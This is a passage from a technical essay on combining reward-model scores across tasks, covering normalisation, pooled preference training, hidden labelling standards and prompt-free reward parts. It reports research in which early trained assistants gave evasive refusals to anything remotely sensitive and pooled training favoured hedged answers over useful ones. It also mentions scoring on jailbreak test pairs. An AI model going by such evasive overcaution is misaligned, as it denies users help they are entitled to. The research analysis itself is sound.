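$$W(\pi) = \sum_t w_t\,u_t(\pi).$$

Now change each task's offset by $a_t$ and its scale by a positive factor $b_t$, so that $u_t'(\pi) = a_t + b_t\,u_t(\pi)$. The total becomes

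$$W'(\pi) = \sum_t w_t a_t + \sum_t w_t b_t\,u_t(\pi).$$

The term $\sum_t w_t a_t$ is the same for every policy, so it can't change their order. The factors $b_t$ can change it unless they are all equal, because each one multiplies its task's weight. A sum over a fixed set of tasks therefore needs comparable units, but not a common zero.

Suppose policy A scores 2.0 on summaries and 0.4 on bug fixes, while policy B scores 1.0 and 1.2. With equal weights, A leads by 2.4 to 2.2. Adding 5 to both bug-fix scores keeps A ahead, 7.4 to 7.2, but doubling them puts B ahead, 3.4 to 2.8. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine which scale to use, so anyone who adds the raw scores has already chosen how much to weigh gains in summaries against gains in bug fixes.

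The offsets cancel only if the mix of tasks is the same for both policies. If one policy steers its users towards coding requests, as in the spreadsheet example, the weights $w_t$ differ between policies, and so does $\sum_t w_t a_t$.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove a converse for three or more options. They assume that the rule satisfies independence and a stronger form of the Pareto condition, and that exchanging the voters' names makes no difference. They also assume that separate changes of offset, together with one shared change of scale, leave the result alone. The only rule that satisfies all this ranks options by the plain sum of their scores.

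It is natural to require that a result stay the same when people exchange names, because each person counts once. Tasks have no such natural count. If a developer splits coding into Python and JavaScript, coding counts twice. Treating all tasks equally therefore settles very little until somebody decides what counts as one task.

d'Aspremont and Gevers show that a common zero can't make up for a lack of comparable units if its position is arbitrary. If a developer adds 1 to the scores on every task, then multiplies bug-fix scores by 3 and summary scores by 2, bug fixes gain a constant of 3 and summaries a constant of 2. A rule whose ranking is unaffected by shared constants and separate changes of scale must therefore also be unaffected by separate constants, so the common zero adds no information. A fixed natural zero, such as "no repair works", is more informative. If all scores are above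 such a zero, a developer can rank policies by the product of their scores, and the order doesn't depend on the units.

A sum also doesn't depend on how the scores are spread across tasks, so a policy that is excellent at code and very bad at advice can beat one that is decent at both. A developer who wants to protect the weakest task could use the leximin rule, which compares policies first on their worst task, then on their next worst if they tie. That requires knowing whether a policy is worse at advice than at code, which is a comparison of levels. Adding 5 to every bug-fix score could change the answer. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, warns that even when both differences and levels are comparable, the available rules cannot take into account a range of questions about distribution.

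### Choosing the units

If the data don't supply comparable units, the developer has to choose them. Someone unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem when comparing how much is at stake under each theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare ways of putting such theories on one scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Each method rescales the scores so that a chosen statistic is equal for all theories. Range normalisation uses the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Variance normalisation uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which amounts to using the standard deviation as the unit.

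Normalising scores by range rather than by variance can change which policy gets the highest total. In the invented example below, a developer measures six policies on bug fixes and summaries, then adds each policy's normalised scores with equal weights. Range normalisation sets the worst score on each task to 0, and variance normalisation sets the mean to 0.

| Policy | Repairs that work | Summary score | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
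|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 3 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| B | 40% | 10 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| C | 80% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| D | 80% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| E | 40% | 2 | 0.2 | −1.37 |
| F | 40% | 0 | 0.0 | −1.99 |

If the scores are scaled so that both tasks have equal ranges, 40 percentage points of working repairs count as much as 10 points on summaries. Choosing A over B then gains 1 unit on repairs and loses 0.7 on summaries, so A scores higher overall. If the scores are scaled to equal variances instead, one unit is 20 percentage points for repairs and about 3.2 points for summaries. Choosing A now gains 2 units on repairs and loses 2.2 on summaries, so B scores higher. The result changes because the range is a different multiple of the standard deviation on each task. On repairs, every policy is at one extreme or the other, so the range is only twice the standard deviation. On summaries, most scores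 are close together, with one very high and one very low, so the range is about three times the standard deviation.

Range normalisation assumes that going from the worst policy to the best matters equally on every task. It depends only on those two extremes, so adding a policy that nobody would use can change the result. If the developer adds a seventh policy that never repairs anything and scores 2 on summaries, the range for repairs doubles to 80 points. A's total stays at 1.3 and B's rises to 1.5, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Variance normalisation also depends on which policies the developer includes. Both methods violate Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count did. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator of the three philosophers, notes that no non-dictatorial normalisation of the kind it considers both avoids this and always picks Pareto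 outcomes. An outcome is Pareto if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

Variance normalisation gives a typical difference between policies equal weight on every task. Suppose all six policies write equally good poems, and their poetry scores differ only because the judges are inconsistent. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation inflates that noise until it counts as much as a real difference in working repairs. Range normalisation has the same fault. Exact ties are the only exception, because the method then leaves the scores unchanged.

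Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalise by variance because they want theories that a person finds equally likely to have equal influence. They argue against range normalisation with the example of Sophie, who gives a 1% chance to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A lie would save her family from a murderer at the door. Giving both theories the same range makes the lie as serious as condemning ten billion people to agony, so the 1% theory determines what she should do. A task that sorts nearly all responses into pass and fail can gain undue influence in the same way.

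They also offer a geometric argument. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so another theory's influence could be measured by its distance from that uniform theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, theories have equal influence when their scores have equal variance. If only the largest deviation counts, they have equal influence when their scores have equal range. The philosophers admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one, and a second argument, based on voting power, also favours variance only under a particular interpretation. Their conclusion is tentative, and their collaborator writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

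The result also depends on whether the developer normalises once for a whole task or separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that normalising each decision separately can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A when each pair comes up on its own. It also stops one decision from counting more than another under the same theory. If every prompt is a separate decision, a choice between two greetings counts as much as a choice between two warnings about poisonous gas. Normalising a whole task at once preserves differences in stakes between its prompts, but if greetings and safety warnings are separate tasks, they still get the same overall spread.

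Giving tasks equal say is open to challenge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. This objection is stronger for tasks. Giving summarising less weight than medical advice is not unfair to summarising, and if bad medical advice does more damage than a clumsy summary, a developer has good reason to weight the two unequally. Neither method can detect that difference in damage, since both use only the scores.

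## What happens when judgements from different tasks are pooled in training?

A developer who pools comparisons of summaries, repairs and warnings in one training set also sets how much each task counts, often unintentionally. A task's influence grows with the number of comparisons it contributes, but it also depends on how much its judges agree and whether the reward model can detect from the text which standard they applied.

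### How much influence each task has

Let $n_t$ be the number of comparisons from task $t$, $N$ the total number of comparisons, and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_t$ the average loss on that task. The pooled loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_t.$$

The shares $n_t/N$ matter when no single setting of the network suits every task. Imagine a crude reward model that responds only to length and gives the shorter of two responses a lead of $\Delta$ on every task. Judges prefer the shorter response in 90% of comparisons between summaries, but in only 30% of comparisons between pieces of advice. Write $p_t$ for these percentages. The derivative of the pooled loss with respect to $\Delta$ is proportional to $\sum_t n_t(\sigma(\Delta) - p_t)$, and setting it to zero gives

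$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,p_t}{\sum_t n_t}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons from each task, 60% of the pooled judgements favour the short response, so the reward model favours short responses for both tasks. With 1,000 comparisons of summaries and 3,000 of advice, the share falls to 45%. The reward model then favours long responses even for summaries, where nine in ten judgements favour short ones.

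Agreement matters because opposing votes within a task cancel out. The 1,000 summary comparisons contain 900 votes for the shorter response and 100 for the longer one, a margin of 800. In 1,000 advice comparisons, the longer response wins by only 400 votes, so 2,000 are needed to balance the summaries. Pairs ranked by a program contain no opposing votes, so if correct mathematics solutions tend to be longer than incorrect ones, those pairs could do a lot to make a reward model favour longer responses in other tasks.

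A reward model that recognises the task from the prompt can fit each task's preferences separately. It can score the shorter summary $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2, above the longer one and the shorter piece of advice 0.85 below the longer one, whatever the proportions of the two tasks in the training set. Extra comparisons from one task then only make the estimates for that task more precise. Real networks fall between this case and a model that can't tell tasks apart, because they can distinguish many tasks but use the same weights for all of them.

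### What training does with a hidden standard

The prompt doesn't always show which standard a labeller used. For the question about household cleaners, one labeller may look for the most useful answer and another for the most cautious, but the reward model receives the same text for both. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model, including a labeller's unstated standard, identity, circumstances or lapses of attention. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which each response wins against the others.

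The theorem assumes a finite set of responses and unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely. The reward model can give each response any score. Each judge picks the better response under whichever standard applies, and picks at random if the two are equal. The loss may include a small penalty on the squared scores, with coefficient $\lambda$, to guarantee that a best fit exists.

Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of all judgements that prefer $a$ to $c$, whatever standard lay behind them, and $\hat{u}$ for the scores at the best fit. There, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. If we absorb constant factors into $\lambda$, this means that for every response $a$

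$$\lambda\,\hat{u}(a) + \sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side adds up how often $a$ actually wins, which is its Borda total. The sum on the left adds up how often the reward model predicts that $a$ wins. Suppose $a$ has a higher score than $b$. Against any third response, $a$ has a higher predicted win rate than $b$. When the two are compared with each other, $a$'s predicted win rate is above one half and $b$'s is below. The penalty term is also at least as large for $a$. The left-hand side is therefore larger for $a$, so $a$ has the higher Borda total. Equal scores give equal totals by the same reasoning, so ranking by score always gives the same order as ranking by Borda total.

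This example uses three answers to the question about cleaners: a full answer that lists the dangerous combinations, a hedged answer that gives a general warning, and a refusal. In 55% of judgements, the labeller looks for usefulness and ranks them, from best to worst, full, hedged, refusal. In the other 45%, the labeller looks for caution and ranks them hedged, refusal, full. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these judgements without a penalty, with the refusal set to zero.

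| Response | Wins against full | Wins against hedged | Wins against refusal | Borda total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Hedged answer | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | 0 |

The full answer wins a majority of judgements against each of the other two responses, but the hedged answer gets the highest score because it beats the refusal every time. The trained scores match each response's total number of wins, but not how often it beats each of the others. They imply that the hedged answer beats the full one in 63% of judgements, when it does so in only 45%.

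Including the refusal changes which answer scores highest, even though the refusal itself scores lowest. If the developer never sampled refusals, the full answer would score higher than the hedged one, because it beats it 55 to 45. The mix of pairs also affects the result. If 80% of comparisons were between the full and hedged answers, and the other two pairs made up 10% each, the full answer would score slightly higher, even with the same labeller preferences.

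Labellers could exploit this too. If those who judge by usefulness falsely ranked the hedged answer last, its total would fall to 0.90 and the full answer would win with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is notorious among voting theorists for rewarding such misreporting.

### Why the winner may not have the highest average value

To average over the two standards, we would need to know how good each answer is under each standard, on a common scale. Suppose the full, hedged and refusing answers are worth 10, 4 and 0 for usefulness, and 3, 6 and 5 for caution. If usefulness has a weight of 55% and caution 45%, the full answer averages 6.85, the hedged answer 4.9 and the refusal 2.25. With these values, the averages agree with all three head-to-head majorities, but Bradley-Terry training still puts the hedged answer first.

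The values for caution might instead be 0 for the full answer, 20 for the hedged answer and 18 for the refusal, perhaps because the dangerous combinations could help a poisoner. The hedged answer would then average 11.2 and the full answer 5.5. The labellers would still rank the answers as before, so we couldn't tell this case from the first using the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons alone, however many it is given.

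The Borda count ignores the size of the stakes because it uses only a response's rank under each standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. For the poorer minority, the information could determine whether they can afford to go. Training on pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though including it has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

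Training does recover the order of the average values when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, meaning that the disturbance to each response's value is independent of the others and follows the same distribution. This is a reasonable description of tired labellers, but not of the dispute about cleaners, where a labeller who looks for caution consistently marks the full answer down and the refusal up.

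Few real datasets meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because most responses appear in only one comparison. The Borda result is therefore most useful as a guide to how training treats kinds of response that recur across many prompts, such as refusals, when the text doesn't show which standard was used to judge them.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Anthropic ran an early test of pooling with reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave crowdworkers two jobs. In one, they asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the reward model learned to score lower. Bai and colleagues largely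 let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The second added 52,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness, which shifted the pool from nearly even to more than two to one in favour of helpfulness. To test how this balance affects reward models, the researchers trained models of several sizes on 42,000 comparisons at a time and varied the share of each kind in steps of ten percentage points.

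Bai and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of helpfulness, comparisons of harmlessness, or a mixture. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which means the response that is better by one standard is often worse by the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both standards, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss on harmlessness comparisons, since they had fewer of them. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Average accuracy over both standards was highest with a multiplier of 2 or 3.

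They suggest that the reward models first classify the prompt and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at the first step. Classification was fairly easy because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke the model. But the models seem not to have separated the two standards completely. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the crowdworkers' level of agreement well, while those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident. Their score gaps were too small, as would happen if they averaged two opposed standards.

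Helpfulness and harmlessness are standards that can apply to the same request, so this experiment gives little evidence about pooling two ordinary tasks. Bai and colleagues tested that separately by adding an existing set of judgements on summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They rewrote the summaries as conversations in which a user asks for a summary of an article. Large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models trained only on that kind. This shows that pooling tasks need not reduce accuracy, but it was an easy case, because every summarising prompt made the task clear and the standards for a good summary rarely conflict with those for a helpful conversation.

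The preference model was accurate on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but early policies that Anthropic trained on its pooled scores gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that these policies scored near the top of the observed range on harmlessness prompts, but only within the normal range on helpfulness prompts. The policies improved faster on harmlessness because they could score well by learning to spot and decline suspicious requests, while being helpful takes much more skill.

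This was made worse because the crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at every turn. Each conversation deteriorated as a result, and the data seldom contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The reward model learned what to avoid, but not that a careful explanation might be better than a flat refusal. Training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

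Anthropic later attributed more of the problem to the judgements themselves. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs, and that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that followed written principles, then pooled these with the human helpfulness labels. The resulting policy explained its objections instead of evading, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than earlier policies of similar helpfulness. The two standards conflicted less because the harmlessness labels no longer favoured evasion.

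### What happens when the prompt gives no clue

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on Anthropic's original labels and found that the models could infer from the prompt whether responses had been judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite one. Responses to a provocation might then be judged for helpfulness, and responses to an ordinary request for harmlessness.

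They then built reward models from the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They also measured the models' within-prompt accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
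|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible values, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A single score trained on both kinds of label kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but the harmful response scored higher in a quarter of the pairs. The harmful response is usually the more helpful one, and its helpfulness can outweigh the harm when the standard behind each label is hidden. This result is consistent with the Borda theorem but doesn't test it closely, because other ways of averaging the two standards would also produce a compromise.

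The same paper includes a sharper test, an artificial experiment in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, each option is worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss makes an option worth either twice its number or nothing. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than option 0.7. But it loses to option 0.7 half the time, and its Borda count is only 0.5, against 0.8 for option 0.7. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used Bradley-Terry training, the resulting scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average value.

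Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and gives the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. If judgements of some kind of response conflict, the model can fit them better by widening its distribution. With the normal version, differences in the mean accounted for 89% of the total variation on helpfulness labels and 77% on harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the two together. The rest came from the spread within each response's distribution, so the method detected the mixture even though nobody had told it which standard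 lay behind each label.

The improvement came from ranking responses by a low percentile of their predicted score distributions. Ranking them by the mean put the harmful response ahead of the refusal more often than the ordinary reward model did. For example, if the harmful response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the harmful response ranks higher by mean. The first percentile of a normal distribution is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is −2.7 for the harmful response and −0.2 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher by first percentile.

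Scoring by a low percentile penalises any response the judges disagree about, whichever side is right. That works for jailbreaks, where the harmful response is the one they disagree about. On the question about cleaners, it would lower the full answer's score, however useful the details are. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored only fixed responses, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy would behave after training on a low percentile. A developer who has recorded which standard produced each label can instead train a separate model for each standard.

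### Disagreement under a single set of instructions

Labellers with the same instructions still want different things, so recording the instructions doesn't reveal every standard they apply. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that keep each labeller's judgement. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, labellers favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

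The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Layout, such as lists and headings, accounted for 20% and 32%, and requests with several reasonable readings for 20% and 22%. Labellers also differed over literary taste, how much expertise to assume, and whether or how to refuse. Mistakes in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%, sometimes because one labeller missed an error that another caught. These figures come from small samples, and the researchers' classifications agreed only moderately. Even so, they are evidence against treating most disagreement as noise.

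Zhang and colleagues also cast doubt on using score gaps to measure agreement. They trained reward models with eight billion parameters on the majority's choice for each pair. On MultiPref, the models gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.79 of being preferred when labellers agreed and 0.80 when they disagreed. Because using the majority's choice removes disagreement from the training data, the researchers also trained models on every individual label. The averages fell to 0.67 and 0.66 respectively, but stayed almost equal. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities were slightly lower for disputed pairs. A large score gap between two responses is therefore weak evidence that people agree about which is better.

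A developer who knows that labellers disagree still has to decide what to do about it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on why their judgements should count at all, and describes three possible roles:

- Extension: labellers apply the designers' own views to more cases than the designers have time for.
- Evidence: labellers supply information about something independent of the designers, which may be a fact or a community's opinion.
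- Authority: labellers represent the public and have a right to help decide how the system behaves.

If labellers apply the designers' views to more cases, a judgement the designers reject is a mistake, and a majority vote is usually enough. A majority vote can also work when labellers report facts, because independent errors tend to cancel out. When they report a community's opinion, a majority vote discards the disagreement, which is part of the answer. When labellers have the authority to decide, how to combine their votes is a question of fairness.

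Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT in the first group, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. He thinks Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness work was seeking evidence, because the crowdworkers used their own understanding of both words. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Such low agreement would be a serious problem if the crowdworkers were meant to copy the researchers, but much less of one if Anthropic wanted an outside view.

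Labellers can play all three roles in one pooled dataset. Labellers who say that a bug fix works are reporting a fact, and a failed test should overrule them. Labellers who choose between two warnings about cleaners may be expressing a view that the developer should not correct. Coyne recommends dividing labelling into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one, including how to combine the votes. The number of comparisons from a task does not measure the task's importance under any of the three roles, even authority, because authority belongs to people rather than tasks.

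## Does a reward model contain a quality signal that does not depend on the task?

Some merits seem to belong to any good response. A summary, a bug fix and a piece of advice should all be clear and free of contradictions. A reward model trained on all three tasks might learn to give higher scores to responses with these merits, whatever the task. Developers would then have some basis for comparing a summary with a bug fix, even though no labeller had compared the two.

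Part of a reward model's score is a task-independent quality signal if it meets two conditions. It must depend only on the response, so that it would be the same after any prompt, and it must measure quality. Part of a score can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, if a reward model gave a point for every hundred words, those points would depend only on the response, but they would measure length.

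Whether you need the prompt to measure a feature is a separate question from whether the feature's effect on quality depends on the task. You can count the words in a response without seeing the prompt, but extra words are a fault in a hundred-word summary and may be welcome in advice. Relevance matters in almost every task, even though you need the prompt to judge it.

### Splitting the score into two parts

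Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, write the score as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{free}}(y) + r_{\text{rel}}(x,y).$$

A reward can be split into a prompt-free part, which depends on the response alone, and a prompt-related part, which is whatever remains. Ordinary training may neglect the prompt-related part. The loss falls whenever the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses grows, and almost every comparison has its own pair of responses. A network can therefore widen the gaps using the responses alone.

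The labellers' judgements don't determine how much of a score depends on the task and how much doesn't. A labeller normally sees a response after only one prompt, so moving points from one part to the other would fit the judgements equally well. The score can still be split because a trained network scores any combination of prompt and response, including a flood summary after a request to fix some code. The split therefore describes how the network generalises, which may differ from what the labellers valued.

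Mao and colleagues took pairs of responses from two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. They replaced each pair's prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset and recalculated the gap between the two responses' scores. The new gaps were centred on the original ones. Evidently, much of the model's preference for one response over another depended little on the prompt.

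It is less clear that this is a fault. No labeller judged the new combinations, so the data don't show what the gaps should have been. If two flood summaries follow a request to fix a function, both are useless, but the clearer one might still deserve a higher score. The random prompts also mix changes of prompt with changes of task, as far as the dataset contains several tasks, so the test can't show whether the gap would survive a change of standard. (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also substitute prompts, but to test whether scores are comparable across them.)

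### Calculating the prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues argue against averaging a response's score over many prompts to find the prompt-free part, because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. In their example, one response scores 1,000,000 after 0.1% of prompts and 0 after the rest, while another scores 0 after those prompts and 1 after the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second averages 0.999, although the second scores higher after 99.9% of prompts.

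They blame the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but both responses in this example follow the same prompts, so any constants would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The problem is scale, because a huge gap on a few prompts outweighs small gaps on all the rest. Averaging the predicted probabilities of preference avoids this, since no probability can exceed 1.

They define the two parts by the choices each would predict. Write $g(x)$ for the score gap between responses $A$ and $B$ after prompt $x$, and imagine four random choices between them, each equal to 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$:

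- $W$ uses the full score and the prompt, and picks $A$ with probability $\sigma(g(x))$.
- $\tilde{W}$ ignores the particular prompt and uses the average of that probability over prompts.
- $Z$ uses only the prompt-related part of the gap.
- $\tilde{Z}$ uses only the prompt-free part.

The mutual information $I$ between two choices measures how much you learn about one by seeing the other. The split has to satisfy

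$$I(Z;\tilde{W}) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\tilde{Z};\tilde{W}) = I(\tilde{Z};W).$$

Under the first condition, the prompt-related part carries no information about which response the reward model prefers overall. Under the second, the prompt-free part shares no more information with the full score than it does with that preference.

A useless split also satisfies both. If the prompt-related gap is plus infinity for every pair and the prompt-free gap is minus infinity, $Z$ is always 1 and $\tilde{Z}$ is always 0, so neither carries any information. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues also maximise the entropy of $Z$, which is highest when the prompt-related part picks each option half the time. They prove that a prompt-free gap $d$ achieves this if, for every pair of responses,

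$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(g(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$d$ is the amount you subtract from every gap to leave the two responses evenly matched on average. The proof doesn't show that this is the only solution. The conditions concern averages over the whole dataset, so a split that leaves $A$ slightly ahead in one pair and slightly behind in another can also satisfy them.

The left-hand side falls as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find $d$ without training another model. Suppose all scores lie between −5 and 5, so that $d$ lies between −10 and 10. For one pair, the gap is 3 after its own prompt and 1 after each of four others, and all five prompts count equally. At the midpoint, $d = 0$, the average probability is 0.78, which is above one half, so $d$ must be higher. At $d = 5$ the average is 0.04, so $d$ must be lower. Halving the interval repeatedly gives $d = 1.34$, which leaves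 a prompt-related gap of 1.66 after the pair's own prompt.

The answer depends heavily on how much weight the pair's own prompt gets. With half the weight, $d$ rises to 2, and with all of it, $d$ is 3 and the whole gap counts as prompt-free. For datasets of unknown origin, Mao and colleagues set this weight by hand. When they can run the model that wrote the responses, they weight each prompt by how likely the model was to write both responses to it. That is more principled, but on a dataset with very different tasks, nearly all the weight would fall on the pair's own prompt, because a model asked to fix a function will almost never write a hundred words about flood defences. Almost any preference would then look prompt-free.

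The search also produces a gap for each pair of responses rather than a score for each response. Suppose that, after three equally weighted prompts, $A$ leads $B$ by 0, 0 and 10 points and $B$ leads $C$ by 0, 10 and 0. $A$ then leads $C$ by 0, 10 and 10. The prompt-free gap is about 1.1 for each of the first two pairs, but about 8.9 between $A$ and $C$. If each response had a single quality score, the third gap would be the sum of the other two, about 2.2, so no such scores could produce all three gaps.

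### Does the prompt-free part count as prejudice?

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on first. At each step they sample some pairs, calculate how far the prompt-free part favours the chosen response in each, and train only on pairs where this gap is below a moving threshold. These include pairs in which the prompt-free part favours the rejected response. The other pairs return to the pool and may be sampled again later.

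They first tested this on datasets with a known flaw, using a reward model with one billion parameters. In one, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned to prefer longer responses and averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models. Training on the selected pairs raised the average to 55.8%.

Another dataset included copies of some of the pairs with the preference reversed and an instruction added to the prompt to justify the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response. A reward model can learn both versions only if it uses the prompt, because the preferences otherwise contradict each other. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a score of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the reversed copies. Selecting pairs raised the score to 51.6%.

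The gains were larger on ordinary data. With 300,000 pairs from a public collection, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when built on Llama 3 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.75 when built on Mistral 7B. A rival method, RRM, which adds artificial pairs with mismatched prompts to the training data, reached 0.77 with Llama and 0.70 with Mistral. Using the improved reward model to pick the best of 32 responses also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test judged by a language model, from 35.8% to 44.7%.

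The method postpones pairs with a large prompt-free gap. It treats the gap as a sign of prejudice, because the reward model scores one response much higher without using the prompt. That accurately describes the length preference that the researchers planted. But a bug fix that doesn't compile is worse than one that does, whatever the prompt, so the method also postpones pairs for which a large gap is correct.

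The results are good evidence that ordinary training relies too much on prompt-free features, but weaker evidence that those features are mostly prejudice. Pairs with a small prompt-free gap will often have a small total gap, so selecting them could also help by training the model more on pairs it hasn't yet learned. Mao and colleagues describe selection by total gap, but their only baselines are ordinary training and RRM. They also don't remove the prompt-free part from the final score. They warn that the total may not be a simple sum of the two parts, and that the prompt-related part isn't accurate enough to serve as a score.

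### Deleting the question in mathematics

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how much a reward model needs the prompt, by deleting the question from mathematics problems and leaving only the solution. The reward models in the paper estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They learn from solutions labelled right or wrong rather than from preferences, so their scores have no arbitrary offset.

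The researchers used the reward models for best-of-n selection with the original question, with the question deleted, and with each solution attached to the wrong question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Policy and reward model | Solutions per question | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
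| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, 8B model scoring the outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, 8B model scoring each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Most of the gain from selection remained in every row after the question was deleted. In the first row, the gain fell by only 0.4 points, but it was only 2.1 points to begin with. The weaker Llama policy leaves more room for selection to help. Its gain fell by 3.0 points from 10.4 with one reward model and by 1.9 from 8.2 with the other.

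Xu and colleagues also measured how much each change to the input affected the scores. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed the scores most, especially on simple word problems, and deleting the question changed them least. They conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent and don't really understand how a solution follows from its question.

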